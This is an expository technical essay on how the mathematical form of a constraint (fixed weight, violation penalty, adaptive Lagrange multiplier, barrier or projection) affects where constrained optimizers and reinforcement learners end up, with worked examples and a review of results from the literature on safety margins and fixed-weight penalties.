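# How the Mathematical Form of a Constraint Shapes the Loopholes an Optimizer Finds

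## Constrained optimization and constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained optimization is the search for the best solution among those that stay within stated limits. Choosing an investment portfolio is a standard example. In Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*, the variables are the amounts invested in different assets, and the constraints are a budget, a maximum and minimum for each asset, and a minimum return. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers use the constrained version mostly for safety. For example, a robot should reach its goal quickly while keeping its collisions below some number.

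A designer can express such a limit mathematically by applying a fixed penalty to each unit of the limited quantity, adjusting that penalty during training, making the penalty prohibitively large near the limit, or moving any forbidden solution to the nearest permitted one. On well-behaved problems, these methods can all reach the same answer. On other problems, they fail in different ways, which a designer can often predict from the formula.

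### Objective, cost and limit

Let x stand for a candidate solution, which may be a single number or all the parameters of a neural network. The objective f(x) is the quantity the optimizer maximizes. The cost g(x) is the quantity the constraint measures, and the limit d is the level the cost may not exceed. The problem is then:

maximize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ d

Many textbooks minimize a loss instead, and some write a constraint as a quantity that must stay at or above zero, so signs differ between sources.

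The allowed set, or feasible set, contains every x that meets every limit. A constraint is active at a solution if the constrained quantity equals its limit there, and inactive if it is below the limit. *Theory of Constrained Optimization*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of minimizing x₁ + x₂ over a disc of radius √2 centered on the origin. The solution is (−1, −1), on the disc's edge. Every small step from there that improves the objective also leaves the disc, because the gradients of the objective and the constraint function lie along the same line. The ratio between these gradients is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, here λ* = 1/2. Under the chapter's complementarity condition, a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint is active.

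The multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable objective improves as the limit loosens. An inactive constraint has a multiplier of zero, because loosening it does not improve the objective.

Two small problems make it possible to check each form of constraint by hand. Both are illustrations made for this text. Problem A has one variable:

maximize −(x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1

Without the limit, the best x would be 2. The objective rises from x = 1 to x = 2, so the constrained solution is x = 1, where the objective is −1. At that point the objective has slope 2 and the constrained quantity, x itself, has slope 1, so λ* = 2. This multiplier is also the rate at which the best objective rises as the limit is loosened. Loosening the limit to 1.01 raises the best objective to −0.9801, a gain of nearly 2 × 0.01.

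### Policies and the constrained Markov decision process

What a reinforcement learner optimizes is a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The rule may be random, for example "brake with probability 0.9". The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem for a policy π is:

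maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected total reward and J_C is the expected total cost, so the formula means "maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost at most d". "Expected" means averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy. Many papers, including *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also discount future rewards and costs, multiplying those that arrive t steps from now by γᵗ, for some γ between 0 and 1.

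Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the CMDP the de facto standard for describing which policies satisfy the constraints, and note that a human selects each limit. They argue for keeping cost separate from reward because a designer who combines them into one score must choose a trade-off without being able to work out before training which one gives the desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe. Expected total cost is only one way to state the requirement, and Wachi, Shen and Sui review seven common ones in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

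Problem B is nearly the smallest possible CMDP, with one state and one decision. The choice is between a safe action with reward 1 and cost 0 and a risky action with reward 10 and cost 100. The expected cost may not exceed 25.

If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its expected reward is 1 + 9p and its expected cost is 100p. The largest p within the limit is 0.25, so the best policy takes the risky action a quarter of the time, for an expected reward of 3.25. One more unit of permitted cost would allow p to rise by 0.01 and the reward by 0.09, so λ* = 0.09. The expected cost is 25, although each run costs either 0 or 100.

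The best policy in a CMDP often chooses between actions at random. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), gives an example with two states, left and right. An agent on the left can stay there, which earns nothing, or move right, which adds 1 to the main reward and subtracts 1 from a second reward whose expected value must not fall below zero. An agent on the right stays there and earns 1 of each reward. Suppose that only the first step counts and that three quarters of runs start on the left. By the post's formula, the best policy then stays on the left with probability 2/3 and has an expected main reward of 0.5. Always staying earns only 0.25, and always moving violates the constraint.

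An optimal policy needs only a little randomness, at least when the constraints are limits on long-run average cost. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for a broad class of finite problems with K such limits, some optimal policy randomizes in at most K states.

The solutions to Problems A and B both lie exactly on the limit, as happens whenever a slightly higher cost would still allow a higher reward.

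### Five ways to write the limit

For reinforcement learning, J_R replaces f and J_C replaces g below. The step size η is a small positive number that sets how far each update moves.

A fixed weight c is a constant price on every unit of cost, above the limit or below it:

maximize f(x) − c·g(x)

A violation penalty of strength ρ is zero while the solution meets the limit and grows with the excess beyond it, here with its square:

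maximize f(x) − ρ·max(0, g(x) − d)²

A Lagrange multiplier λ is a price that training raises while the cost exceeds the limit and lowers while there is slack:

maximize f(x) − λ·(g(x) − d), with λ ← max(0, λ + η·(g(x) − d))

A barrier of strength μ is a term that grows without bound as the solution nears the limit from the allowed side:

maximize f(x) + μ·log(d − g(x))

A projection replaces a forbidden point by the nearest allowed one, for instance after every step uphill on the objective:

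x ← the point of the allowed set nearest to x + η·∇f(x)

Authors use the word "penalty" for both of the first two formulas, which causes some confusion. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) distinguish the two in *Position*, a paper against fixed penalties in deep learning. They criticize only the fixed weight and accept violation penalties as principled constrained methods. One of their complaints is visible in the fixed-weight formula, which does not contain the limit d. A designer who uses a fixed weight chooses a trade-off, which only indirectly determines the resulting cost.

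For any given λ, the multiplier formula differs from the fixed-weight formula only by the constant λd. Ramirez and colleagues point out that an adaptive multiplier with its step size set to zero is a fixed weight. With a nonzero step size, λ responds to the measured cost. An algorithm that updates the solution and the multiplier together in this way is called a primal-dual method.

Unlike the two kinds of penalty, the barrier requires the search to start strictly inside the allowed set, because the logarithm of zero or a negative number has no real value. Boyd and Vandenberghe describe a preliminary phase that finds such a starting point or certifies that none exists.

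Projection requires computing the nearest allowed point, which takes one line of code for a box or a ball but can itself be a hard optimization problem for a set like "all policies whose expected cost is at most 25". In reinforcement learning, designers sometimes correct individual actions instead, using a safety filter, which replaces a forbidden action before the agent carries it out.

On a problem with a strictly concave objective and a convex cost, the five forms largely agree if the fixed weight equals λ*, the strength of the squared penalty grows without bound, the barrier's strength shrinks to zero, and the multiplier settles at λ*. For CMDPs, *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* cites a related result that the duality gap is zero if some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The best value of the multiplier version then equals the best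 value of the constrained problem, but this does not guarantee that an algorithm working on the multiplier version will end up with the right policy.

### Three kinds of loophole

A loophole is behaviour that scores well under the constraint as written or enforced but defeats its purpose. Plain gradient steps on a simple formula are enough to produce a loophole, even though the word suggests cunning.

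Some loopholes arise because the transformed problem has a different solution from the constrained one. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, another textbook chapter, returns to minimizing x₁ + x₂, this time on the circle of radius √2 itself, and replaces the constraint with a squared penalty. The true solution is still (−1, −1). At penalty strength 1, the minimizer is near (−1.1, −1.1), outside the circle. At strength 10 it is much closer to the true solution, but with a squared penalty the two generally differ at every finite strength. This gap comes from the penalized problem rather than from a failure of the optimizer, so running the optimizer for longer at the same strength would not close it.

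The gap can be much larger than that. Ramirez and colleagues consider minimizing cos(x) between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) ≤ ε for some ε between 0 and 1. The constrained solution puts sin(x) exactly at ε. If a penalty c·sin(x) with fixed weight c replaces the limit, the minimizer for every c below 1 is π/2, the same as with no limit. For every c above 1 it is 0, where sin(x) is 0 but the objective is at its maximum. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie, so no weight gives the constrained solution.

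A transformed problem can also have too many solutions. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) states that fixing the multiplier at λ* is equivalent to solving the original constrained problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows why this claim is too strong. If the constrained solution has to randomize, it ties with infinitely many other policies for the best score at λ*, so it can't be identified by its score alone.

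In other cases the formula is sound, but training never settles on its solution. Adaptive multipliers are the standard example. The usual update adds up past violations, and Spoor and colleagues note that this can make training oscillate, with frequent violations. Averages can hide these violations. If training on Problem B alternated between policies with expected costs of 0 and 50, the average would be exactly 25, but half the policies would break the limit. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) therefore uses a stricter measure that counts only the positive part of each policy's error, so a policy below the limit cannot offset one above it.

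The swings matter less in a simulator, where a violation harms nobody and a designer may care only about the final policy. Ray and colleagues expect more training to move into the real world, where violations during training also do damage, and they recommend reporting the average cost over all of training alongside the cost of the final policy.

Finally, the constraint may measure the wrong thing. The harm can then happen even if the solver is perfect and the policy meets the limit exactly. Ray and colleagues consider the objection to their own approach that a designer can also get a cost function wrong, so constraints may only move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. They reply that a cost such as "do not physically strike a human" should carry over between tasks better than a reward does, and that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They offer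 the first point as a conjecture. Even if it is correct, it only makes a good cost function easier to reuse, and designers would still need a way to detect a bad one.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, identify a fault of this sort in the expected-cost limit itself, which counts rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones. In Problem B, a cost of 100 in a quarter of runs and a cost of 25 in every run have the same expectation, and both meet the limit. If 100 stands for a broken leg and 25 for a bruise, a designer may well care which the agent produces, but none of the five formulas distinguishes them while g remains the expected cost.

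## Why the best allowed solution usually lies on the limit

An optimizer that stops exactly on its limit may be working correctly. Boundary-riding, which means operating at or very near the limit, is mainly a property of the constrained problem. Suppose a solution has some slack and arbitrarily small steps can still raise the objective. If the cost varies continuously, a small enough step uses only part of the slack and gives a better allowed solution, so the original solution was not the best. The best allowed solution can therefore have slack only if it is at a peak of the objective. The only peak in Problem A, x = 2, is forbidden, so the best allowed solution lies on the limit.

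The argument is simpler for CMDPs because an agent can mix policies. If an allowed policy has slack and a forbidden policy has a higher reward, the agent can follow the forbidden policy with a small enough probability, and the allowed one otherwise, to get more reward and still stay within the limit. So if a limit on expected cost lowers the best achievable reward, the best allowed policy has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit.

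The best allowed solution can lie inside the limit when an agent cannot mix actions. If the agent in Problem B had to either always or never take the risky action, its best allowed choice would be never to take it. It would then leave all 25 units of permitted cost unused, even though it would earn 9 more units of reward without the limit. If an objective has several peaks, the best allowed solution can also be a lower peak well inside the limit.

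### Complementary slackness

The formal version of the argument is the complementarity condition from the disc example, usually called complementary slackness:

λ*·(g(x*) − d) = 0

Either the cost equals the limit or the multiplier is zero. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove this for problems with strong duality, meaning a duality gap of zero. Rewritten for maximization, their proof is one chain:

f(x*) = max over x of [f(x) − λ*·(g(x) − d)] ≥ f(x*) − λ*·(g(x*) − d) ≥ f(x*)

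The equality is strong duality. The first inequality holds because a maximum is at least as large as the value at any one point, including x*. The second holds because λ* is not negative and x* meets the limit, so the subtracted product is at most zero. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so the product must be zero.

If the limit were 3, the solution to Problem A would be x = 2, with one unit of slack and λ* = 0. If the limit were exactly 2, the slack and the multiplier would both be zero. CMDPs with a strictly safe policy also have zero duality gap, so the same rule applies to policies.

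### The multiplier as a price

Let v(d) be the best achievable objective under limit d. Boyd and Vandenberghe derive a bound that, for maximization, reads

v(d′) ≤ v(d) + λ*·(d′ − d) for every other limit d′

Tightening the limit costs at least λ* per unit, and loosening it gains at most λ* per unit.

In Problem A, v(d) = −(d − 2)² for limits up to 2. Tightening the limit from 1 to 0.9 lowers the best objective from −1 to −1.21, a loss of 0.21, compared with the 0.2 predicted by λ* = 2. Loosening it to 1.1 gains only 0.19. In Problem B, λ* is 0.09 for every limit between 0 and 100, so the prediction is exact. λ* is also the reward an optimizer can gain per unit of violation, if the violation is small and undetected.

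The multiplier λ* can't be arbitrarily large if some policy stays well within the limit. Putting such a policy into the chain above gives f(x*) ≥ f(safe) + λ*·(slack of the safe policy), so λ* is at most the difference in reward divided by that slack. For Problem B this bound is (3.25 − 1)/25 = 0.09, which equals λ*. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) uses the general form for CMDPs with H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, where λ* is at most H divided by the slack. The bound is weak when even the safest policy barely meets the limit, and tightening the limit slightly may then greatly reduce the best achievable reward.

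### Estimated costs and safety margins

The discussion so far assumes that the optimizer has the exact cost, but in practice it usually has an estimate from a finite number of runs. If measurements scatter symmetrically around a true mean equal to the limit, half of them exceed the limit. For the best policy in Problem B, the average cost over 100 runs has a standard deviation of about 4.3, and roughly 45% of such averages exceed 25.

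Selection tends to make this worse. An optimizer compares many candidates by their estimated costs, and a candidate whose cost it underestimates appears to have room under the limit for more reward. The candidate it picks is therefore more likely than an average one to have a true cost above its estimate.

A solution on the limit can also break it if conditions change after training. Suppose wear on a machine raises every cost in Problem A by 5%. The solution x = 1 then costs 1.05 and breaks the limit, while x = 0.9 would cost 0.945 and stay within it.

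The usual remedy is to train against a tighter limit, d − kσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured cost and the designer chooses k. If the measurements are normally distributed and their true mean equals the tightened limit, about 16% of them exceed d at k = 1 and about 2% at k = 2. If the distribution's shape is unknown, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality guarantees only that at most 20% exceed d at k = 2.

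By the sensitivity bound, this margin lowers the reward by at least λ*kσ. With σ = 0.05 and k = 2, the limit in Problem A becomes 0.9 and the loss is the 0.21 found above. In Problem B, a margin of two standard deviations of a 100-run average lowers the limit to about 16.3 and the reward from 3.25 to 2.47, a loss of about a third of what the risky action adds. Averaging over 10,000 runs would shrink σ tenfold and cut the loss to about 0.08. However, more data does not reduce the part of a margin that guards against wear or other changes after training.

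### What zero violation costs in theory

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, asked how many samples a learner needs to meet each of two goals, given a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action. "Relaxed feasibility" requires a reward within ε of the best possible and lets the cost exceed its limit by up to ε. "Strict feasibility" has the same reward target but doesn't let the cost exceed the limit at all. The relaxed goal needs no more samples, up to constants and logarithmic factors, than a problem with no constraint.

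To meet the strict goal, the learner has to tighten the limit by some Δ in its estimated model. The bound on lost reward then includes the term 2Δλ*, where λ* is the multiplier of the estimated problem. One Δ comes from the tightening, and the other is there because the truly best policy may look up to Δ less safe in the estimated model than it is.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, drop the simulator, so that the learner has to gather its data by running episodes. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, and ζ the largest slack any policy can achieve. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs

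- SAH³/ε² episodes if small violations are acceptable
- SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes for zero violation

The second number is larger by a factor of H²/ζ². If the safest policy gets only H/10 below the limit, this factor is 100.

This factor comes from the reward lost by leaving a margin. A learner could reach zero violation by tightening the limit by Δ and then exceeding the tightened limit by at most Δ. The tightening reduces reward by up to ΔH/ζ, so Δ must be about εζ/H to keep the loss near ε. Substituting that smaller tolerance for ε in the first formula gives the second. The algorithm uses Δ = ζε/(2H), so the margin accounts for at most half of the permitted reward loss. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for the simulator setting, so no algorithm can avoid the extra samples there in the worst case.

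Related problems use similar margins. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) tightens a limit on long-run averages by εζ/32. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) shows that shifting the limit can remove a primal-dual method's average violation while keeping the average reward within order ε of the best. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) recommends a pessimistic estimate of an uncertain limit if strict adherence matters most.

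Most of these guarantees cover an average over policies or a mixture policy, so individual policies used during learning may still break the limit. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) addresses these violations with two algorithms. The first requires one strictly safe policy in advance. It runs that policy until it has enough data, then considers only policies that meet the limit under a deliberately high estimate of cost. With high probability, no policy it runs has an expected cost above the limit. The second requires only that a strictly safe policy exists and that its cost is known. It tightens the limit by a margin that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes. Early episodes can still break the original limit, but the total violation stays below a fixed bound however long training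 lasts.

High cost estimates also have a drawback, because the learner assigns them to actions it has rarely tried, avoids those actions, and never finds out that they are safe. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) describes the first algorithm's pessimism as ensuring safety but hampering exploration. The algorithm compensates by adding a large bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions.

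### Whether constraints hold on new data

Classifiers trained on labelled examples show directly what happens when the margin is too small. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints with Applications to Fairness, Recall, Churn* (2018) reports tests with limits on rates, such as how often a classifier gives a positive answer for a group. On a business-record task with 16 regional constraints, violations ranged from 0 to 0.095 on the training data and from 0.075 to 0.19 on the test data.

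How well a constraint holds on test data seems to depend most on the number of examples behind it. In the Adult dataset, one constraint concerned Black people and was based on 345 positive examples for training and 42 for validation. A constrained classifier with low violations on both sets did no better on the test set than an unconstrained one. This is unsurprising because a rate measured on 42 examples can have a standard deviation of nearly 0.08. Training and test results were much closer on the larger datasets.

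One possible fix is to enforce the constraints on data the model has not fitted. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018), Cotter, Gupta and colleagues set up training as a game in which one player fits the model on the training set and the other enforces the constraints on a separate validation set. They found that the constraints held significantly better at evaluation. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) tested data splitting on the Adult dataset and found that it only marginally raised how often the constraint held, and that it made the error rate more variable because less data was left for fitting the model. The paper's own method lets the designer choose how often the constraint should hold on new data. It achieved the chosen frequencies in the experiment, which ranged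 from 60% to 95%.

Ramirez and colleagues concede that a constraint satisfied in training may fail on new data, but they point out that requirements enforced through fixed-weight penalties need not generalize any better.

### When the limit already contains a margin

There is a good case for going all the way to the limit. Suppose harm in Problem A begins at x = 1.1, and the designer set the limit at 1 to stay below that point. The solution x = 1 then already has a margin of 0.1. Tightening the limit to 0.9 would worsen the objective by 0.21 to guard against harm that the original limit already prevents.

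Unneeded slack can also reduce performance in practice. In an experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Training with an adaptive multiplier gave an average of 70% and reached 84% accuracy. The nearest fixed weight that met the requirement gave an average of at least 75%, with only 74% accuracy.

This case depends on the margin being sized for an optimizer. A limit written for human operators, who may approach it only occasionally, can include an allowance for rare lapses. An optimizer that stays at the limit uses up that allowance on every run. A margin for wear also does not cover errors in the learner's cost estimates. Whoever writes a limit should therefore state which errors its margin covers, so that the designer of the training procedure can add a margin for the others.

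The form of the constraint adds an offset of its own, even when the optimizer knows the cost exactly. For Problem A, where the constrained solution is x = 1, the five formulas give the following results:

| Form | Setting | Resulting x | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | c = 1.8, 2 or 2.2 | 1.1, 1 or 0.9 | Outside, on or inside the limit, depending on c |
| Violation penalty (squared) | ρ = 99 | 1.01 | Just outside |
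| Adaptive multiplier | λ starts at 0 | Varies during training; 1 if it settles | Around the limit, then on it |
| Barrier | μ = 0.02 | About 0.99 | Just inside |
| Projection | Any positive step size | 1 | On the limit |

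## Fixed weights on a constraint

In the table above, a fixed weight can put the solution outside, on or inside the limit, depending on the value the designer chose. Fixed weights are still common. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who fine-tune large models by reinforcement learning often set the weights by hand and keep them throughout training. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robot-control models, treats fixed weights as the straightforward approach, but notes that they make the balance between reward and cost sensitive to the chosen weight.

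### A price without a level

With a fixed weight, Problem A becomes:

maximize −(x − 2)² − c·x

The slope of this expression is zero at x = 2 − c/2, which does not depend on the limit. A weight of 1 gives x = 1.5, which breaks the limit. A weight of 2 gives x = 1, exactly on the limit. A weight of 4 gives x = 0, where the objective is −4, although the limit allows −1.

With a fixed weight c, the optimizer keeps increasing the penalized quantity as long as each extra unit adds more than c to the objective, so the final amount depends on how much there is to gain. If the objective were tripled to −3(x − 2)², the old weight of 2 would give x ≈ 1.67, even though each unit of x is as harmful as before. With an explicit limit, the solution would still be x = 1.

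In Problem B, an agent that takes the risky action with probability p has an expected score of

1 + 9p − 100cp = 1 + (9 − 100c)·p

For any c below 0.09, the score rises with p, so the best policy always takes the risky action and has an expected cost of 100, four times the limit. For any c above 0.09, the best policy never takes the risky action, and its reward is 1 instead of 3.25. At exactly 0.09, the value of λ*, every policy scores 1, which is an example of the tie described earlier. For a similar reason, no fixed reward produces the required behavior in some monitoring tasks where an agent has to divide its time between several places.

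### Solutions that no weight reaches

Ramirez and colleagues argue against fixed weights for non-negotiable requirements. Their reasons are that the weighted and constrained problems can have different solutions, that finding a suitable weight takes a lot of work, and that weighting a requirement allows it to be traded away during training.

Their cosine example, minimizing cos(x) between 0 and π/2 subject to sin(x) ≤ ε, supports the first premise. The constrained solution is x = arcsin(ε). For ε = 0.6, this gives x ≈ 0.644, a loss of 0.8, and a multiplier of λ* = ε/√(1 − ε²) = 0.75.

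The weighted version minimizes cos(x) + c·sin(x). Its second derivative, −cos(x) − c·sin(x), is negative everywhere between the endpoints, so the curve is concave and its minimum must be at an endpoint. The weighted loss is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, so the minimizer jumps from one end to the other at c = 1. Setting c to λ* = 0.75 does not recover the constrained solution, where the weighted loss is 1.25, the highest value in the interval, compared with 1 at the left end and 0.75 at the right.

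A graph with cost on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis shows why. As x goes from 0 to π/2, the point (sin x, cos x) traces a quarter circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0). All points with the same weighted loss lie on a straight line with slope −c. Minimizing the weighted loss means sliding this line as far towards the origin as possible while it still touches the curve. Because the quarter circle bulges away from the origin, the line always last touches it at one of its ends.

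In general, a weighted sum can reach only the points of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, the shape of a string stretched tightly underneath the curve. For the quarter circle, the string is a straight line that touches the curve only at the two ends. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard terms "supported" for a trade-off that is optimal under some weighted sum and "unsupported" for any other. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) notes that weighted sums tend to produce extreme solutions and considers them problematic when the curve's shape is unknown in advance.

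Ramirez and colleagues adapted the example from *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (Degrave and Korshunova, 2021), which compares training to a pebble rolling down a tilted plane. Changing the weight changes the tilt. On a curve like the quarter circle, this affects only how many starting points lead to each end. Real trade-off curves often have stretches of both shapes, where a small change in the weight can make the solution jump from one reachable stretch to another. Designers usually can't predict the jump, because finding the curve's shape near the limit would require solving the constrained problem there.

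The difficulty takes a different form in CMDPs. If an agent may mix two policies, it can reach every point on the straight line between them, so the trade-off curve cannot have an unreachable bulge. In Problem B the curve is a straight line from cost 0 and reward 1 to cost 100 and reward 10, so every policy ties at c = 0.09. If the policy is a neural network that cannot represent the mixture, the curve may still have an unreachable bulge.

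Adapting the weight does not by itself solve the cosine example. Ramirez and colleagues report that plain multiplier updates either oscillate around the solution or stop at an endpoint, and Degrave and Korshunova's follow-up post describes runs on a similar curve in which the limit had no effect. Once Ramirez and colleagues added enough damping, the multiplier method found the right x at every limit they tested. Damping makes the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as to accumulated past ones.

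### The cost of finding a weight

Even where a suitable weight exists, the designer has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small image classifier that was allowed to keep at most 50% of its connections active. They tried a very low and a very high weight, then repeatedly halved the remaining range on a logarithmic scale until the result was within one percentage point of 50%. This took seven full training runs:

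| Weight | Active connections |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 1 | 25.3% |
| 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 0.221 | 50.5% |

The experiment does not show that a poor weight harms performance. Ramirez and colleagues write that the weight of 1 met the limit but reduced performance, but training accuracy was 99.97% in that run and at least 99.96% in all seven. A designer who only needed to get below 50% could have used the result from the run with a weight of 1.

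Larger networks can be harder to control. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022), Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues trained an 18-layer image classifier with a range of penalty weights. More than 80% of the network stayed active as the penalty weight rose through several orders of magnitude, then the share suddenly dropped below 40%. When they set the desired share as a constraint, training reached it consistently.

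The classification experiment with the 70% requirement used equal numbers of both classes, so the requirement conflicted with accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 fixed weights from 0 to 100. The 14 smallest gave an average probability between 50% and about 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adaptive multiplier, and 15 of these step sizes reached the target.

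This result shows that the outcome is sensitive to the weight, but a suitable weight may well exist. The grid has no value between 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might find one there that works. In the successful runs, the multiplier settled inside that gap, at about 1.83 to 1.86, so a designer could try a fixed weight in that range next. The multiplier still has the advantage, because it reached this range within a single run.

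The search for workable weights grows quickly with the number of requirements. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained game agents to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time. They then added requirements to stay off forbidden terrain and to avoid running out of energy, each 99% of the time. Testing seven weights per requirement took 7 training runs for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for three. Many of the weights worked for the first requirement alone. Only two of the 49 pairs produced an agent that met all its requirements and performed well, and none of the 343 triples did.

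A weight that works in one setting may not work in another, because its effect depends on the scale of the reward and the training algorithm. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reimplemented a task in which a simulated robot has to run without using too much torque. In the original implementation, a weight of 0.1 reduced the reward to −0.4, but in the new one, a weight of 1 left a reward of about 1,500. At weights of 10 and 100, the robot met the torque limit by not moving.

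Changing a weight can also have little effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with one reward for correct answers to mathematics problems and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a difficult test by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share rose clearly only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to obtain. When they gave it only for correct answers, lowering the weight had a steadier effect, so a better-designed reward can make a fixed weight easier to adjust.

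The driving experiments by Girgis and colleagues show that an agent can violate a constraint more often when the penalty is too small. They started from a model trained to imitate human drivers, which scored 0.651 on a benchmark that gives zero to any scene with a serious violation. Further training with fixed weights lowered the score in all four versions, to between 0.445 and 0.623. In each version the car made more progress along its route but left the drivable area more often. Two versions with explicit limits and adaptive multipliers scored 0.743 and 0.774. The four fixed-weight versions used only two sets of weights, so testing more weights might have narrowed the gap.

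### Requirements turned into prices

The third premise would matter even if tuning took no effort. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a developer can relax a requirement by lowering its weight, and that this can pass for routine tuning. A language model that must never give unsafe answers may then give a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, although nobody decided to allow this. Raising a stated limit, by contrast, is a visible change that others can contest.

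A developer could write the limit down elsewhere, for instance in a test that every model must pass before release. That would restore much of the accountability, but the training objective would still not include the limit, and the developer would have to choose another weight and retrain after each failed test.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) shows that a weight can imply a requirement far from any that people would endorse. It calculates the collision rates that various reward functions imply are acceptable. Suppose a completed trip earns 1, staying parked earns 0, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores −10 in total. Driving then breaks even with staying parked at ten completed trips per crash. If a full trip is 10 kilometres, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car covers more than about 105 kilometres per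 collision.

Knox and colleagues could apply such checks to nine published reward functions. Seven of them gave a higher score to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for legally drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 and still count as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but errors in it could hardly explain a factor of 2,000.

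These collision penalties may be low for a practical reason. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. A severe collision penalty can teach an agent that still drives badly to stay parked, so it never learns to drive better. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it as the agent improves, until it reflects the real harm of a collision.

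### When a fixed weight is a reasonable choice

Problem A shows that a fixed weight can give exactly the right answer on a well-behaved problem. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states a general theorem that, for concave objectives with convex costs, each efficient trade-off can be reached with some set of weights. A trade-off is efficient if no quantity can improve without another getting worse. The designer still needs to know λ*, and an objective that is not strictly concave can produce ties like those in Problem B.

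Weighted sums are also useful for exploring a trade-off before anyone has set a limit. *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization* (2019), which balances the reliability of ceramic parts against their cost, describes weighted sums as usually an efficient way to compute a rough picture of the available trade-offs, although they can miss good compromises.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a fixed weight fits into ordinary training software and that moderate tuning often gives acceptable results, but they reply that an acceptable trade-off may still break a requirement. The adaptive multiplier lengthened their training runs by only about 5% in one experiment and 2% in the other, so the engineering effort may matter more than computing time, especially if the multiplier needs damping.

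A third counterargument is that a constraint met in training may fail on new data, as the previous section discussed. The fourth is that constrained problems can be hard to solve. Ramirez and colleagues answer that a weighted problem is just as noisy and non-convex. This is only partly convincing, because training on a fixed score has a stationary target, whereas an adaptive multiplier keeps changing the score and can itself cause oscillations.

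The remaining counterargument is that some quantities are preferences, with no unacceptable level. Ramirez and colleagues agree that a fixed weight may suit these better. For example, if a company pays a constant price for electricity, that price is the correct weight on energy use, and an arbitrary limit could prevent worthwhile uses or allow wasteful ones.

A cost can also be harmful at every level and unacceptable above a certain level. A designer can then combine a weight with a limit. If each unit of cost in Problem A does harm worth 1, the weight alone gives x = 1.5, and the limit lowers this to 1. If each unit does harm worth 3, the weight alone gives x = 0.5, so the limit has no effect.

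## Penalties that start at the limit

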